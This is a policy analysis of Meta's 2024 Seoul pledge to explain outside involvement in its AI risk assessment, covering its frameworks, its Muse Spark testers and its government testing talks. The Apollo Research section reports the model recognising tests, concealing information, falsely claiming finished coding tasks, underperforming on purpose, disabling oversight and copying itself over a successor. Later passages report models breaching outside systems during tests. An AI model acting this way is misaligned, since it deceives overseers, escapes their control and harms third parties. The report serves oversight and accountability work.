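# Meta's 2024 Seoul pledge to explain how governments and outside evaluators take part in its AI risk assessment

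## What the pledge asks of Meta

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises about how companies develop and release the most capable AI models. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the summit as a follow-up to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park six months earlier. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models, was one of the sixteen. The other signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. In the last promise, Commitment VIII, each company agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks of its models, the adequacy of its safety framework and its adherence to that framework.

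A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, divide the contents into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. Before the earlier Bletchley meeting, British officials had encouraged developers to publish such policies, and they described the request in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. At Seoul the companies promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework that month and a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, in April 2026.

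Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, signed just before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported this on 7 February, the same day that officials added names to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories, including Meta, had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey that METR, a non-profit evaluator of AI models, updates from time to time.

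The signatories agreed on no penalty for breaking their commitments and appointed nobody to check on them. Volunteers have done the checking, among them the Midas Project, a watchdog group that grades the signatories in its Seoul Tracker. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but added that regulation would have to accompany them. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quotes both him and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. Clegg spoke of Llama 3, open-source safety tools and streamlining international initiatives, but did not mention outside assessment.

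### The wording of Commitment VIII

Commitment VIII requires Meta only to "explain" how governments and outside evaluators take part in its risk assessment. It sets no date, place or audience for the explanation. However, it appears under the heading of transparency to outsiders, "including governments", and in the preamble the companies promise to demonstrate how they have met the commitments by publishing a safety framework. The framework is therefore the natural place for the explanation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, took the same view in November 2024, in a footnote to its *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that has firms explaining the matter "within their framework". A public report on a particular model would presumably also satisfy the pledge, since anyone can read it. The Forum's main text is narrower than the pledge. It recommends that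 companies indicate how outsiders helped to develop the framework, "if applicable", and leaves to later briefs how third parties might assess adherence.

Because the pledge asks companies to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", a company may do all its assessment in-house, provided that it tells people so. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* left those words out, reporting that the companies had committed to explaining how outsiders "are involved in the risk assessment process", which makes it sound as though outsiders always take part. A company that involves no outsiders still has to say so. Otherwise, someone reading its framework cannot know whether none took part or the company preferred not to mention them.

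The pledge covers the involvement of "external actors, such as governments, civil society, academics, and the public". These four groups are only examples. A commercial testing firm is external too, although it belongs to none of them, so a company that hires one would also need to explain the firm's role. A non-profit evaluator fits under civil society.

It is less clear whether the pledge covers people who test a model on their own initiative. Meta released its Llama models with open weights, so anyone can download the model parameters, run them and test them. On a strict reading, a researcher who does so takes no part in Meta's "process" of assessing risk unless Meta uses the findings in its own assessment. A more generous reading would count publication itself as a way of involving outsiders, and Meta could explain it as such. Even then, the research that follows comes too late to change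 the decision to release that model.

The first of the three tasks is to assess a model, for example whether it could help a novice make a pathogen. The second is to assess the policy, and whether the risk would stay tolerable if the company followed it. The third is to check whether the company did what it promised. The last two need separate checks because a company can fully comply with a weak framework or ignore a good one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between these two, calling them "adequacy reviews" and "compliance reviews".

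Four kinds of outsider and three tasks make twelve combinations. The table gives an invented example of what a company could report in each.

| | Risks of the models | Adequacy of the safety framework | Adherence to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governments** | A state institute tests a model before release | Officials comment on the level of risk the company would tolerate | A state body inspects the records of a release decision |
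| **Civil society** | A non-profit evaluator runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities | A policy group criticises a draft of the framework | A non-profit reviewer compares internal records with the framework |
| **Academics** | University biologists judge the model's answers about pathogens | Risk researchers examine whether the planned safeguards would suffice | A university team interviews staff about how they applied the rules |
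| **The public** | Users report dangerous behaviour, and the company counts the reports in its assessment | Anyone may comment on a draft before adoption | A citizens' panel questions managers about a release |

For a real company, each cell can hold a description of what outsiders do, a statement that they do nothing, or no information. Few people would expect Meta to have a citizens' panel, but it could fill two cells by stating in one sentence that the public has no part in the second and third tasks.

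### Promises to involve outsiders

Elsewhere in the same document, the companies promised to involve outsiders, and a critic who confuses those promises with Commitment VIII will judge a company too harshly or too leniently. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. Under Commitment I, risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", whether from independent evaluators, home governments or other bodies those governments consider suitable. Under Commitment II, companies should set their thresholds, the points at which a risk would become intolerable, with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate". That phrase gives companies considerable discretion. The preamble gives them less, because the signatories affirm without that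 qualifier that they will carry out "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats.

Under Commitment VII, companies promise to be open about how they carry out Commitments I to VI, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted actors, such as their home governments, as appropriate. The exception covers only Commitments I to VI, so a company cannot rely on it when declining to say whether outsiders take part in its assessments, although it may have good grounds for withholding what those outsiders found. Commitment VIII seems to require more than a private explanation to a government, because it belongs to a group of promises about openness to external actors in general, of whom governments are only one kind.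 A company could still argue that a private explanation is enough because Commitment VIII lacks the word "publicly".

"Home government" means the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. Meta's is the United States, whose testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commitment VIII also covers the role of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) if it helps to assess Meta's models, because it is a government body, though not part of Meta's home government.

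In the preamble, the signatories also accepted that their approaches to all eight commitments might change, and promised to tell the public when they did and why. Under this promise, Meta must publicly explain any change to how governments or outside evaluators take part in its risk assessment.

California introduced a similar legal duty in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained on more than 10^26 computing operations must describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". As under the Seoul pledge, a developer may answer that there was no outside involvement. The statute carries civil penalties, but its two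 provisions on third parties cover model risks and the effectiveness of safeguards, and do not require a company to report whether any outsider checks its adherence to its framework.

### Consultation, red-teaming, evaluation and audit

Companies describe very different arrangements as work with outsiders, and few of these arrangements can serve all three tasks.

In a consultation, the company asks for views but makes the decision itself. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement*, a scale of public participation, defines consulting as obtaining feedback on analysis, alternatives or decisions, and treats informing people as a separate, weaker level. Consultation can help with the first task, since a virologist can say which threat scenarios are realistic, and with the second, since outsiders can argue that a threshold is too high. It is nearly useless for the third, because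 the people consulted know only what the company tells them about its conduct.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the definition from a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), red-teamers may be staff, volunteers at hackathon-like events, workers for crowdwork vendors or professional security firms, so the word alone is no evidence that an outsider took part. When contractors do the work, the company chooses them, pays them and normally sets their brief. Their attacks can expose faults in the model, but don't show whether the framework is strict enough or whether staff obeyed it.

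An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests a model and, unlike a contract red-teamer, draws its own conclusions. Financial independence is not enough, because developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that third-party assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independence of method and supply expertise the company lacks. These contributions help with the first task, especially in pre-deployment testing, when the results can still change the decision to release. An evaluator who knows risk management could also take on the second task, because Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for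 the study of organisations as well as models.

They define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, intended to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. This form suits the third task. Homewood and colleagues prefer the word "review" for a voluntary check against a company's own policy, and regard audits as more formal and usually more reliable. They list evidence a reviewer could use, including organisation charts, internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code. By May 2025 two signatories, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning such reviews, so the third column of the table is realistic.

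But an audit against the company's own framework does little for the second task. If the rules are lax, passing the audit shows only that the company followed lax rules, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards as well. They wrote mainly with closed models in mind and say only some of their proposals apply to open weights. Open weights help least with the third task. Anyone who downloads a Llama model can test it, but the download contains no record of how Meta decided to release it.

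### Three invented companies

Suppose that a first company writes in its framework: "No outsider takes part in assessing our models, our framework or our adherence to it." If the sentence is true, the company has fully met the letter of Commitment VIII, because every cell of the table has an answer. The company has probably broken the preamble's promise of external red-teaming, and some may think its practice reckless, but neither is a breach of Commitment VIII.

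A second hypothetical company gives a university laboratory and a state institute access to every model before release, and delays releases when they find something serious. This very likely makes its models safer, but the company has still broken Commitment VIII because it publishes nothing about the arrangement. Confidentiality is a weak excuse, since the company could say "A government body tests our models for biological misuse before release" without revealing a name or a result. The company would still be in breach if the institute told the public about the tests, because the company itself promised to explain them.

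The first company passes and the second fails because the pledge makes sense as a rule about what readers can rely on, and an outsider's work gives the public no assurance if the public has never heard of it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which examined an earlier set of American pledges, concluded that future pledges need clear definitions and a way for the public to verify them. Commitment VIII has neither, and the next case is difficult because nobody defined "involved".

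The third company writes only that it "works with experts" to assess its models. In its favour, the signatories set no minimum level of detail, and readers do learn from the sentence that the company consults somebody. Real graders have given similar wording a little credit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 10 per cent for third-party vetting of test methods to a framework whose developer had built its tests "in collaboration with experts", and noted that the experts might not be external.

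That remark is also the best argument against the company. An employee with a doctorate is an expert, so the sentence does not establish that any outsider took part, let alone how. It is also nearly impossible to prove false. Brundage and colleagues observe that verifying a company's claims has limited value when the claims are trivial, and almost any developer could truthfully say that it works with experts. Even if the sentence said "external experts", a reader could not tell whether they had joined a phone call or spent a month testing, and the second and third tasks would remain unaddressed.

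On balance, the third company has not kept the pledge, though it has come closer than the second. It could easily fix most of the shortfall by stating, "Academics from outside the company review our biological tests before release; no outsider assesses our framework or our adherence to it."

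## What Meta has disclosed about academics and outside testers

Meta has disclosed far more about outsiders in its reports on particular models than in its safety frameworks. The frameworks refer in general terms to "external experts". The safety report on Muse Spark, the model Meta launched in April 2026, includes the names of several testers, many of their results and, in one case, the hours they worked.

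### The two frameworks

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta said external experts might take part at three points: workshops to identify new threat scenarios, the design of tests for those scenarios, and the risk assessment of a model. It used conditional phrases such as "where relevant" and did not identify any of the experts. Unlike Anthropic and G42, Meta did not commit to an outside check on whether it followed its framework.

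Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 successor, keeps all three roles and their conditions. Meta mentions external experts six times in the opening summary and the chapter on governance and transparency, each time with "where appropriate", "when appropriate" or "where relevant". This is slightly better than "works with experts", because "external" rules out employees. But with those qualifiers, all six sentences could be true even if Meta consulted no external experts.

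The workshops come closest to the second task, assessing whether the framework is adequate. Meta derives its list of catastrophic outcomes from them, so an outsider who attends may influence what the framework covers. This still falls short of assessing the framework, because an expert could attend without seeing the level of risk at which Meta would hold a model back.

For the third task, Meta relies on its own people. An internal governance function reviews risk management and oversees compliance, and the board of directors supervises the whole process. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework confidentially to the governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The last two are the executives who approve models for release. The accountability provisions give outside reviewers no role.

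For Commitment VIII, the new framework's most useful addition is a promise to publish a preparedness report with each release. Meta promises to describe in these reports, among other things, the access it gave to "internal and external evaluators". This moves the explanation from the framework to the model report, which is sensible because the testers may change from one model to the next. Meta announced the framework and the first such report in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post that doesn't name any outside testers.

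### Llama and the case for open weights

Meta's earlier disclosures about Llama were less detailed. Its technical paper on Llama 3, published two months after the Seoul summit, described a study of whether the largest Llama 3.1 model would help people plan a chemical or biological attack. Pairs of participants had six hours to write a plan, some using only the internet and others using the model as well. Meta designed the study with specialists in such weapons, whom it identified only by field, and found no significant advantage for the pairs who used the model. For a similar study of cyberattacks, it recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff. Meta's model card for Llama 4, published in April 2025, mentioned expert-designed tests for chemical and biological risks, which could also describe tests designed by its own scientists.

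Meta has a stronger argument than these documents suggest, because publishing a model's weights gives outside testers much more independence than any contract with a closed developer. Meta points out in its 2026 framework that publishing weights lets the wider community assess a model independently, and it expects this to improve risk evaluation in general. A hired tester sees what the developer chooses to show, for as long as the developer allows. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes the present system of access for evaluators as voluntary. But nobody can withdraw access from a university group that has downloaded a Llama model. The group can choose its own questions, retrain the model to remove its safeguards, publish without permission and let others repeat the work.

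But such testing comes too late to stop the release. If the university group finds that the model gives real help with a pathogen, Meta cannot recall the copies. The finding might still affect later decisions. Under the framework, Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar existing ones, and what outsiders learned about an older model could enter that comparison. Besides telling people they are free to test its models, Meta would then need to explain whether it reads their results, how it collects them, and what weight it gives them.

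In any case, the argument no longer applies to Meta's leading model, Muse Spark, which is closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) noted on launch day that this was a departure from the company's open strategy. Outsiders can use Muse Spark through Meta's chatbot. Since July 2026, developers have been able to build on its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, through a programming interface, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Neither route lets anyone examine the weights, and before release only people whom Meta admits can test such a model. An account of who those testers are and what they may do therefore matters more for Muse Spark than it did for Llama.

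### Apollo Research's test of Muse Spark

Before Meta released Muse Spark, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a version of the model saved shortly before launch, which Meta calls a "near-launch checkpoint" in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). There is some evidence that Apollo reaches its own findings. Its *Scheming research* page, which lists its work for developers, records that it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

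Apollo's main finding was that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model, meaning that the model recognised when it was being tested. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark often labelled scenarios as "alignment traps" and concluded that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. It also named Apollo. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if it behaves well because it has spotted the test. Meta published the ranking, but neither its launch post nor its report's section on evaluation awareness includes the rate.

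Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes other results. Apollo tested for covert action, in which a model misrepresents, omits or conceals information. When Apollo put no strong pressure on the model, it found covert action in 8 per cent of cases on average. The rate rose to 30 per cent for impossible coding tasks, where the model falsely claimed to have finished. In tests that stated how performance would affect deployment, the model underperformed at a rate of 32 per cent, which might mean that it was hiding its abilities.

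Meta described two more alarming behaviours in words rather than numbers. Under strong incentives, Muse Spark tried to disable oversight at "significant rates", and it "often" copied itself to another server and replaced its successor there. Meta fairly points out that these were artificial scenarios built to provoke such conduct, but a reader cannot compare "often" with the figure for another model. To its credit, Meta also printed Apollo's warning that the model's awareness made it hard to tell genuine alignment from gaming the tests, even though this weakens the fairly reassuring 8 per cent figure.

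Meta then ran a follow-up on its own evaluations. An automated classifier read Muse Spark's reasoning and separated the runs in which the model voiced suspicion of a test from those in which it did not, and Meta compared the scores. It found a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations:

| Evaluation | Measure | Runs with suspicion | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Correctly declines to answer | 82% | 57% |
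| CharXiv Missing Images | Invents content for an absent image | 14% | 32% |
| IHEval | Score for following the right instructions | 0.87 | 0.82 |

In all three evaluations, the model did better when it suspected a test, which is the worrying direction. The figure "3 of 20" may also understate how common the effect is. Meta's detailed analysis gives three out of 10 evaluations, and the larger total apparently includes tests in which the model voiced no suspicion and so could not have shown a difference. However, the comparison shows only a correlation. The questions that arouse suspicion may simply be easier, and Meta calls the result preliminary.

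Meta concluded that the finding was no reason to hold back the release, mainly because the affected evaluations had nothing to do with dangerous capabilities, though it wanted more research. On the chemical and biological tests that Meta checked, at most 2.1 per cent of the model's answers expressed suspicion, so the reasoning seems sound for those risks. It is less convincing for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer oversee or correct an AI system. For that risk, Meta used Apollo's tests as evidence of how the model tends to behave, and those were the tests the model recognised most often.

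That use of the results shows that Apollo took part in Meta's assessment of the model's risks, and Meta said so publicly. Most of the public detail comes from Meta, which chose what to include. Apollo's own entry, dated 26 May 2026, lists the areas it assessed and repeats the main finding in one sentence. Apollo had no entry for Muse Spark 1.1 on a list that ran to July 2026, but this is weak evidence that it didn't test that version, since the entry for the first Muse Spark appeared almost seven weeks after launch.

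### Contractors, consultants and a part-owned tester

The fullest description of an outsider's work concerns HandshakeAI, a firm whose staff tried by hand to get the model to break its rules. Meta reports that they had access to several versions before release, spent about 149 hours on the work and could not see the model's reasoning. Of 58 attempts against the version with extended reasoning in Meta's chatbot, 9 succeeded. After Meta changed the system, the testers retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, and two still worked. This account makes clear what the testers did, what access they had and what changed as a result. But their priorities were sexual, violent and other crimes, and self-harm, so the exercise had little bearing on the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address.

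Consultants did more on chemical and biological risks. Meta names Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio, and says they helped to model threats, design tests and interpret results. It named the same four in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a version of the model that reasons for longer. Faculty, a British AI company, worked with Meta on 44 tasks that represent the points where an attacker would normally fail, from making an agent to escaping afterwards. The experts disagreed so much about which errors would ruin an attack that Meta left those judgements out of the published scores.

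The consultants' work contributed to an assessment in which Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" without safeguards. Meta could not rule out that the unprotected model would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. Under its framework, Meta then had to put safeguards in place before release. The findings were issued by Meta, not the consultants.

Scale AI ran the private portion of FORTRESS, a test of resistance to seriously harmful requests, and Meta describes the evaluation as independent. But in June 2025 Meta had paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as Chief AI Officer (Fortune, 2026). Under Meta's framework, the Chief AI Officer is responsible for the entire evaluation process. Muse Spark had a risk score of 20.3, worse than Claude Opus 4.6 at 13.0 and better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 29.8, which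 suggests that Scale AI did not favour Meta. Even so, Meta should disclose the stake wherever it calls the evaluation independent.

### PropensityBench and Irregular

PropensityBench is a set of 5,874 scenarios that test whether a model would choose a dangerous action, such as overriding an industrial safety warning, if it had the tools. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Scale AI led the work, with contributors from Google DeepMind, Netflix and two other universities. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*, Meta scientists ran it on Muse Spark before release, and the model showed less inclination to take harmful actions than leading rivals.

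Meta seems to have used academic work in its assessment without involving academics. The university describes Meta's scientists as the people who did the testing, and nothing in its account suggests that the Maryland researchers handled the model, chose the settings or checked the scores. Meta could have used any published test this way without the test's inventors knowing. The researchers arguably had a part in the assessment because they wrote the test, and whoever writes a test shapes the result by deciding what counts as dangerous and how much pressure to apply. Meta could explain their role in a sentence, but the explanation would have to come from Meta, not the university.

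The other case is about the quality of outside testing. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached another organisation's systems during a test by Irregular, an independent firm. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model access to the internet. The test showed what the model would do with a live connection, which no review of documents could have shown, but it did so by accident and at the cost of a breach at an uninvolved organisation. Independence therefore doesn't guarantee that an outside tester is competent, and a good explanation of outside involvement would cover how testers contain a model as well as who they are. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked Meta about the company's own containment and about who authorises weaker safeguards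 during tests. Addressing these questions to Meta seems right, since a developer that commissions a test remains answerable for it.

### Three rows of the table

The table below covers civil society, academics and the public, so it leaves out commercial firms such as HandshakeAI, Faculty and Irregular. The last two columns are based on the 2026 framework's opening summary and its chapter on governance and transparency.

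| | Risks of the models | Adequacy of the safety framework | Adherence to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Civil society and specialist evaluators** | Apollo Research tested Muse Spark before release; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, advised on biological risks | External experts may join workshops on threats "where relevant"; no names | Internal checks only; no statement on outsiders |
| **Academics** | Meta's staff ran a test that university researchers helped to write | Could be among the external experts; no names | Internal checks only; no statement on outsiders |
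| **The public** | Anyone can test open-weight models after release; Meta also draws on "external sources" to identify incidents | No information | Employees can report breaches; no information about the public |

The first column has an entry in every row, and most of the content dates from 2026. In the third column, Meta describes only what insiders do, so readers have to infer that outsiders do nothing. That inference is probably correct, but Meta would have been clearer if it had said that no outsider checks its adherence.

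### Law or pledge

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, three months before Muse Spark's release, may explain some of the recent openness. The law requires only large developers to report on third-party evaluators. Meta's revenue is far above the law's threshold, but it is less clear whether Muse Spark used enough computing power for the law to apply. In the launch post, Meta claimed that its new methods could match an older Llama model with less than a tenth of the computing power, but it gave no total.

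The 2026 framework appears to have been written with the statute in mind. Meta promises to review the framework at least once a year, give reasons for redactions and send authorities summaries of the risks from models in internal use. The statute contains a version of each of these duties. Meta's whistleblowing provision also uses the statute's phrase "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". Meta says that "evolving regulatory requirements" may lead it to publish further reports.

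However, the law concerns catastrophic risks, so it did not require Meta to describe HandshakeAI's work on self-harm or ordinary crime. Competitors' practices probably also influenced Meta. Apollo Research lists assessments for OpenAI's published safety documents from August 2024 onwards, and by 2026 a leading developer without similar assessments would have stood out.

An explanation still counts under Commitment VIII if a statute compels it, but Meta's motive for disclosing affects what to expect next. If the law is the main cause, Meta will keep describing who tests its models, which the law covers, and stay vague about who judges its framework or checks its adherence, which the law doesn't cover. Its disclosures so far fit that pattern, though they would look much the same if no outsider had ever judged the framework or checked Meta's adherence to it.

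## What is known of government testing of Meta's models

There is no public record of a government body testing a Meta model before release. Government institutes have tested a Llama model after Meta published its weights. In 2026 Meta negotiated with American officials over an agreement that would let them test its models earlier.

### What a testing agreement provides

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST lists these duties on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the name CAISI had taken by November 2026. UK AISI tests models for the British government.

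An agreement with CAISI covers testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model can do instead of what it will refuse. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can take place in classified environments. A private evaluator would struggle to match that, because the details that make a weapons test realistic may be secret.

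The developer receives the findings. When the first agreements were made, NIST said the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. Any changes are voluntary, and the developer still decides whether to release the model.

Because Muse Spark is closed, outsiders can test it without its safeguards only if Meta supplies a suitable version. Meta had such a version, a "helpful-only" model that had not gone through alignment training, and used it for some of its own tests of dangerous capabilities.

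### Tests on record

In the clearest example of a government test, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, ran its first joint exercise on Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean experts led the work. According to the network's fact sheet, they tested general academic knowledge, multilingual ability and a tendency to invent facts, largely to learn how institutes could test together. Meta had published the weights four months earlier, so the institutes didn't need its help and their results came too late to affect the release. The exercise did not cover weapons or cyberattacks, the main concerns of a safety framework.

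British officials had a more distant connection with Muse Spark. Meta tested the model on AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of whether AI agents will carry out harmful multi-step tasks, written by researchers at UK AISI and the security firm Gray Swan AI. Muse Spark complied with 26.0 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 10.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. As with PropensityBench, Meta could use the published test without involving the people who wrote it.

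Meta's own documents contain little about governments. In its governance section, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says that the executives who approved the release consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, but that section does not mention governments. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* and its 2026 successor provide for external experts, who could include officials.

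Meta's most direct comment on UK AISI came in April 2024, a month before the Seoul pledge, when Nick Clegg told Politico that AI companies could not satisfy a separate tester in every country and that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute. That is a reason for keeping British testers out, but Meta has not put it in a framework. UK AISI has tested Meta's rivals and published what it found. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests.

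Other American tests may have gone unreported. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The following month, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause had exceptions or did not last, because CAISI has posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June. If CAISI publishes less, the public depends more on developers to say whether officials tested their models.

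Meta has had two other dealings with the US government that are easy to mistake for risk assessment. Fortune (2025) reported that around the start of 2024 Meta signed up to help CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, develop guidelines. In September 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal purchasing, added Llama to a programme for government agencies. GSA (2025) said it had verified that Llama "meets federal requirements". Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) presented the arrangement as a way for agencies to "test, adapt, and deploy AI". Here, "test" means that agencies try out software for their own work, which has little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

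### The dispute of June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic reached their agreements with the American institute in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier two to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. Meta, which had launched Muse Spark about four weeks before, was not among the companies named.

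On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". Meta was free to refuse, because the order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", although Herald Business wrote that companies must allow the review.

Three weeks later, on 23 June, the New York Times reported that the administration had been pressing Meta by email to submit its models, and that Meta was the only major US developer not to have agreed. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that this account rested on the newspaper's own reporting, not on any official disclosure. Whether Meta was the only one also depends on which developers count as "major", since Amazon develops its own models and signed the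 Seoul commitments but is not among the five companies with announced agreements.

*US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described the talks between Meta's policy team and the Commerce Department as tense. A department spokesman called them standard practice. Francis Brennan, speaking for Meta, said the company shared the government's goal of American leadership in powerful and safe AI and was working through the details. The headline of Hale (2026) gives Brennan's reply as "We hope to sign the agreement soon." Brennan did not say which details were delaying the agreement.

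### What has happened since

Neither Meta nor CAISI appears to have announced a signed agreement since then. Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to developers in July, again without any public sign of a government test. On 4 August, Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, gave examples of recent releases on which companies had worked with the government, all from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Forlini did not present the examples as a complete list, so Meta's absence is only weak evidence that it had not done the same.

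On the same day, Meta attended a White House meeting about the voluntary review system that officials had drawn up under the June order. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Meta had not seen the details beforehand. Two days after the meeting, Nolan reported that the companies there had agreed to the arrangement. Meta has apparently accepted government review in principle, but this is different from signing with CAISI, because officials from several parts of the administration will run the reviews. Meta's acceptance also does not show that it has submitted a model.

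The terms are secret, and the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, CBS News reported. Press reports suggest that the system covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, although a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Companies should reportedly submit a model when it is almost ready for launch, and the government would hold it in a high-security environment with limited access even for the developer's staff. The tests concern hacking, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). If they cover nothing else, they would miss the chemical and biological risks for which Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" without safeguards.

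The arrangement appears not to cover open-weight models. If Meta releases another powerful open-weight model, it may have no clear way to offer it for federal review under the arrangement, though it could still make a separate agreement with CAISI.

Government testing also gives the public only limited assurance. In *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of tests it cannot see. In November an Associated Press story, carried as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reported that officials at the testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. These are reasons to want more detail about any test of Meta's models, but a secret test could still find a dangerous fault in time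 for Meta to fix it.

### The Paris Call and the EU's code

Meta has stayed out of two other arrangements that involve outside testing. One is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". Meta, Google and the United States did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Not signing is little evidence of a company's attitude to testing, since the promise is weak and Google already has an agreement with CAISI.

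The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. It gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Act itself still applies to the models Meta offers in the EU. Kaplan gave a public reason for rejecting the code, but Meta has given none for its long delay with CAISI.

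### Whether staying out broke the pledge

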